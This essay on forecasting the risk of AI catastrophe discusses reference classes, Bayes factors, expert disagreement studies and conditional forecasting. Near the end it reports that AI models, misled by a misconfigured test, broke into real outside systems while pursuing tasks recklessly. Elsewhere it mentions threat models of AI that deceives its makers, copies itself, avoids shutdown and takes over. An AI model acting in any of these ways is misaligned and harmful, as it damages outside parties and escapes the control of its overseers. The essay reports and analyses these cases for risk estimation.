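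They compare AI with two risks that can be estimated well. Car insurers have records of thousands of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change an estimate by 20%. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, though it has never happened, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often larger ones should occur. AI catastrophe has neither a close reference class nor an established theory, so estimates of it rest on personal judgment. Those estimates varied widely in the 2022 existential risk tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

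People often defend such judgments by pointing to the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record is almost no evidence of skill at judging rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better Brier score.

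That number is so large because their two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions obscures the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, and only about 800 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. Overestimates of rare events can therefore be detected in principle, but not from records as short as the Good Judgment Project's.

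Narayanan and Kapoor suspect published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, which encourages people to round up. These biases are plausible, but others push estimates down. For example, superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Nobody has measured whether the upward or the downward biases are larger.

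A more technical objection is that reasonable people need not converge on a probability, however much evidence they see. Astronomers who start with different estimates of an asteroid's path will soon agree, because they share a theory of how asteroids move and each observation narrows the possibilities. But one person may expect AI systems to deceive their makers and eventually take over, while another expects institutions to keep them in check. If both views predict the same events up to the present, the likelihood ratio for those events is 1, so each person's posterior equals their prior. Some news may even move their estimates further apart, as when a model finds many flaws in software and the first person sees a dangerous attacker while the second sees a tool for fixing the flaws.

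The definition of the event adds to the problem, because no observation can confirm that humanity has lost control permanently rather than temporarily. Two people who each write a precise test for "permanent loss" will probably write different tests, and so estimate the probabilities of different events.

The argument from shared predictions is only as strong as its assumption that people on both sides have predicted the same events. They may agree about the past year of AI news and still disagree about what a test will find next year, or about how companies will respond to an accident. People who argue about AI risk constantly appeal to claims about computing, economics and politics, and evidence can support or undermine many of these claims. As a remedy, those who make the argument propose that both sides agree on early signs of catastrophe and on which way each sign should move their estimates.

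### Separating ignorance from risk

To address the same difficulty, Lohn would ask experts for three quantities instead of a single probability. Lohn calls certainty that a catastrophe will happen "Belief", and the sum of Belief and ignorance "Plausibility".

Such figures might show where people disagree. Skeptics who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and worried experts who put it at 25% could have the same Belief in it, 0.05%. Their estimates would differ because the skeptics had a lot of evidence against catastrophe and the worried experts had almost none. The two groups could then stop arguing about the case for catastrophe and examine the case against it. But nobody asked these people for their Belief or Plausibility, so this is only one possible reading of their answers.

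Combining several experts' estimates is harder. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined Belief of 4.2% and another gives 3%. The second rule treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance, which raises Plausibility to 32%. These rules assume that the experts are independent, but experts on AI risk have mostly read the same papers. For people judging the same evidence, Lohn recommends a different method, similar to averaging.

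Lohn still advises policymakers to ask for a probability as well. This is good advice because a government that refuses to estimate the risk must still decide how much to spend on reducing it, and in doing so it will treat the risk as large or small. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that governments have to prioritize and don't worry much about alien invasions. Ranking AI above aliens requires some judgment of how likely each one is. The estimate often doesn't have to be precise. If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 1%, the government doesn't need to know whether the risk is 3% or 30%, but it would if the threshold were 10%.

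Researchers can also test subjective probabilities on other subjects. People in geopolitical tournaments made useful forecasts without any formal model, and Freitas-Groff argues for reference classes on similar grounds, saying it seems best to approach new problems with methods that have worked where people could see the results. Such track records are a reason to prefer careful forecasters and methods, but they give much less support to any particular number for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would expect aliens to land within a year just because someone with an excellent record on elections had predicted it.

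### An estimate with stated Bayes factors

*My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) is an unusually complete public example of updating from a prior. Robins began with 11 claims listed by Liron Shapira, who hosts debates on AI risk. Anyone who rejects the prediction of doom is supposed to accept at least one of them. Robins gave a 15% chance that AI that outperforms people at all significant cognitive tasks will not arrive by 2040, a 20% chance that people would identify and stop a misaligned system, and a 50% chance that the most powerful AI will not try to take over. He combined his answers in a flowchart to get a 30.63% risk of doom by 2040.

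He treated this figure as his prior and applied three factors to it.

| Evidence | Factor |
|---|---|
| Earlier predictions of humanity's doom have all failed | 0.75 |
| Superforecasters give a very low risk | 0.2 |
| AI developers and senior officials act as if the risk is small | 0.6 |

Robins multiplied 30.63% by 0.09, the product of the factors, and got 2.76%. However, a Bayes factor should multiply the odds, not the probability. The odds for 30.63% are 0.44, and multiplying those by 0.09 gives 0.040, or a probability of 3.8%. His method would even lower a prior of 100% to 9%.

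In a 2026 follow-up, he gave the original result as 3.38%, from a starting figure of about 37.5%. The difference comes entirely from the starting figure, because 37.5% × 0.09 is 3.38%. In odds, the drop from 37.5% to 3.38% is from 0.6 to 0.035, a combined likelihood ratio of about 1/17. His stated factors multiply to only about 1/11, and applying them to the odds would have given 5.1%. By multiplying the probability instead, he made the update considerably stronger than his stated factors implied.

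The three factors are probably not three new pieces of evidence. Superforecasters presumably know that earlier predictions of doom failed, which may be one reason their estimates are low. If so, the first two factors partly count the same thing. As a commenter on Robins's post pointed out, the superforecasters' figure he used, 0.12%, also came from a Forecasting Research Institute study that had deliberately recruited people with low estimates. A low estimate from such a group is unsurprising, so that result alone should have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The median among all the superforecasters in the earlier tournament was also low, at 0.38%, and would have been better evidence.

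The third factor depends on how well informed the developers and officials are and how free they are to act. One commenter, who works in government, would ignore it because senior officials know less about emerging risks than Robins supposed. Without that factor, Robins's method gives 4.6%.

The factors may also have pulled the answer back toward what he already believed. Before doing the calculation, Robins put the risk between 1% and 5%. The list of claims produced a figure at least six times as high, and the three factors then brought it back to the middle of his original range. He acknowledged that this looks like confirmation bias but said he had started with an open mind. Another commenter suspected that he would have chosen different factors if the list had produced a different figure, which one calculation can't confirm or rule out. Edwards had the same suspicion about students who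 could see the running odds. A forecaster could guard against this by writing down the ratios before working out the prior.

A year later, he raised his estimate to 17.42%. His answers to the claims now gave 42.22%, and he abandoned the first and third factors. He decided that failed religious prophecies were a poor comparison for warnings from leading scientists, and that developers may see a risk and carry on anyway. He also stopped using a Bayes factor for the superforecasters and took a weighted average instead, with 60% of the weight on their median of 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050:

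0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

If he had kept the old factors, the new answers would have raised his estimate only from 3.38% to 3.80%. He acknowledges that almost the entire increase came from the change of method. The new method also depends on an arbitrary choice of how to average. With an ordinary average, the result can't fall below 16.9% (40% of his own figure), however low the superforecasters' estimates are. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights would have given about 5%. The superforecasters were also estimating something somewhat different from what he was, the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity.

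Publishing the calculation made all these problems visible. Readers could not have found the double counting or replaced a factor if he had given only his earlier intuitive range of 1% to 5%.

### What would change people's minds

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the source of the 0.12% figure, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out which evidence matters to whom. They brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

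The skeptics' median was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates attributed this to the reaction of governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. The difficulty of killing every last person doesn't explain it either, since the medians for the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years were 1% for the skeptics and 32% for the worried group.

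Participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. For each crux, a participant estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the risk of catastrophe if it was. The table gives the medians for some cruxes with a deadline of 2030. The starting medians for the risk of catastrophe were 25% and 0.10%.

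| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance of event | Worried group: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1.0% |
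| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

Each participant's answers imply a likelihood ratio. One worried participant, whom the researchers call Yael, put the overall risk at 22.9%. Yael gave the evaluators' finding a 31.5% chance and said that it would raise the risk to 30.5%. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of the finding in a world heading for catastrophe is

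0.305 × 0.315 / 0.229 = 0.42

and in any other world it is

0.695 × 0.315 / 0.771 = 0.28

The likelihood ratio is 0.42/0.28, or about 1.5. Yael expected this finding to be fairly common even in worlds that avoid catastrophe, so it would not be very strong evidence.

The skeptics' medians imply a much higher ratio of about 10, since the finding would raise their estimate from 0.10% to 1.0%. But the medians in the table can come from different people, and the skeptics disagreed with one another. One of them, called Blake, would have raised their estimate only from 0.20% to 0.22%, a ratio of 1.1.

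Whether evaluators would find these abilities was the best crux for bringing the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. If evaluators found the abilities, Yael's and Blake's estimates would be further apart in percentage points than before. The estimates would move closer if there were no such finding by 2030, because Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's could hardly fall any further.

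A crux could have closed most of the gap in expectation only if the participants already disagreed strongly about whether it would happen. A person's expected future belief should equal their present belief, so a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to their estimate ever reaching 1%. The researchers also did not ask how several surprising answers together would affect anyone's estimate, so their results may understate the effect of a run of bad news.

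Each group's most informative crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the skeptics and alignment researchers for the worried group. Updating on such a change is sensible if those people are likely to have learned something new. But if each member of a group waits for the others to update first, the group may respond too slowly to evidence. If they all update because one of them did, they will count the same evidence many times.

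On the mathematics question, neither group thought in 2023 that AI was likely to solve novel problems by 2030, but both said that if it did, their estimates of catastrophe would change little. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem. People who stand by their answers have no reason to become much more worried because of this, and anyone who has become much more worried has learned that their conditional estimates were wrong.

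The disagreement was partly about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would lead to at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The typical worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical skeptic by 2450. Near-term cruxes can't directly test a disagreement about events centuries from now. Most of the crux questions resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much accuracy on them should affect trust in a forecast for 2100.

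In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified networks of forecasting questions that would be informative about AI risk. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters took part. Their final question was whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The forecasting site Metaculus invites the public to answer this question twice for each of four early indicators, once assuming the indicator happens and once assuming it doesn't.

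Pairs of conditional estimates make it easy to check whether a forecaster is consistent. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 8% if an indicator happens, 2% if it doesn't, and 4% overall. These figures imply that the indicator has a one in three chance of happening. If the forecaster actually thinks it has a one in ten chance, at least one of the figures has to change.

### Updating on the 2026 break-ins

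In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In an assessment that September, Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

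Suppose that two forecasters both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 5% before hearing this news. The numbers that follow are invented.

The first forecaster thinks there was a 60% chance of such incidents by late 2026 if a catastrophe is coming, and a 20% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, and the estimate rises to 13.6%. The second forecaster puts these chances at 90% and 85%, so the ratio is about 1.06 and the estimate rises only to 5.3%.

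The first forecaster has to defend the 20%. Even in safe futures, companies test their models' hacking skills and sometimes set the tests up wrong. A model that believes it is in a simulation may then attack a real system without intending harm. To keep the ratio at 3, the forecaster has to explain why models in most safe futures would have noticed that the systems were real and stopped, or why companies in those futures would have prevented the mistake.

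The second forecaster has to justify the 85%. Someone who thought such incidents were almost inevitable should have been surprised if none had happened. On these figures, the absence of incidents would have had a likelihood ratio of 10/15 and lowered the estimate to 3.4%. If this forecaster said in 2025 that AI models would not break into real systems, the 85% seems to have been chosen in hindsight. They could still claim that the incidents were equally unlikely in both kinds of future, but they would need to explain why recklessness in today's models is not evidence about how later ones will behave.

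Both forecasters also have to decide what counts as evidence. The break-ins may be a bad sign, but Anthropic's decision to publish them may be a good one. Some worried participants in the 2023 study reasoned this way about the evaluators' finding, saying they would be less worried if tests revealed dangerous abilities in time. If the first forecaster thought that, given the break-ins, such openness was half as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not, the combined ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5 and the estimate would be 7.3%.

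Treating the four incidents as separate pieces of evidence would also be a mistake. Giving each a ratio of 3 would multiply the odds by 81 and raise the estimate from 5% to 81%. But similar models were taking similar tests at the same company, so after the first incident the others were much less surprising, whether or not a catastrophe is coming.

In Robins's revised estimate, the same kind of news raised the risk in one way and lowered it in another. After a year that included several such incidents, he was less confident that intelligence makes AI systems behave morally. But he raised his estimate of the chance that people would identify and stop a misaligned AI from 20% to 30%, because the warnings had come gradually and companies and officials were paying attention. Together, all his changes to the list of claims raised the estimated risk from 37.5% to 42.2%, a likelihood ratio of about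 1.2 for the whole year's news.
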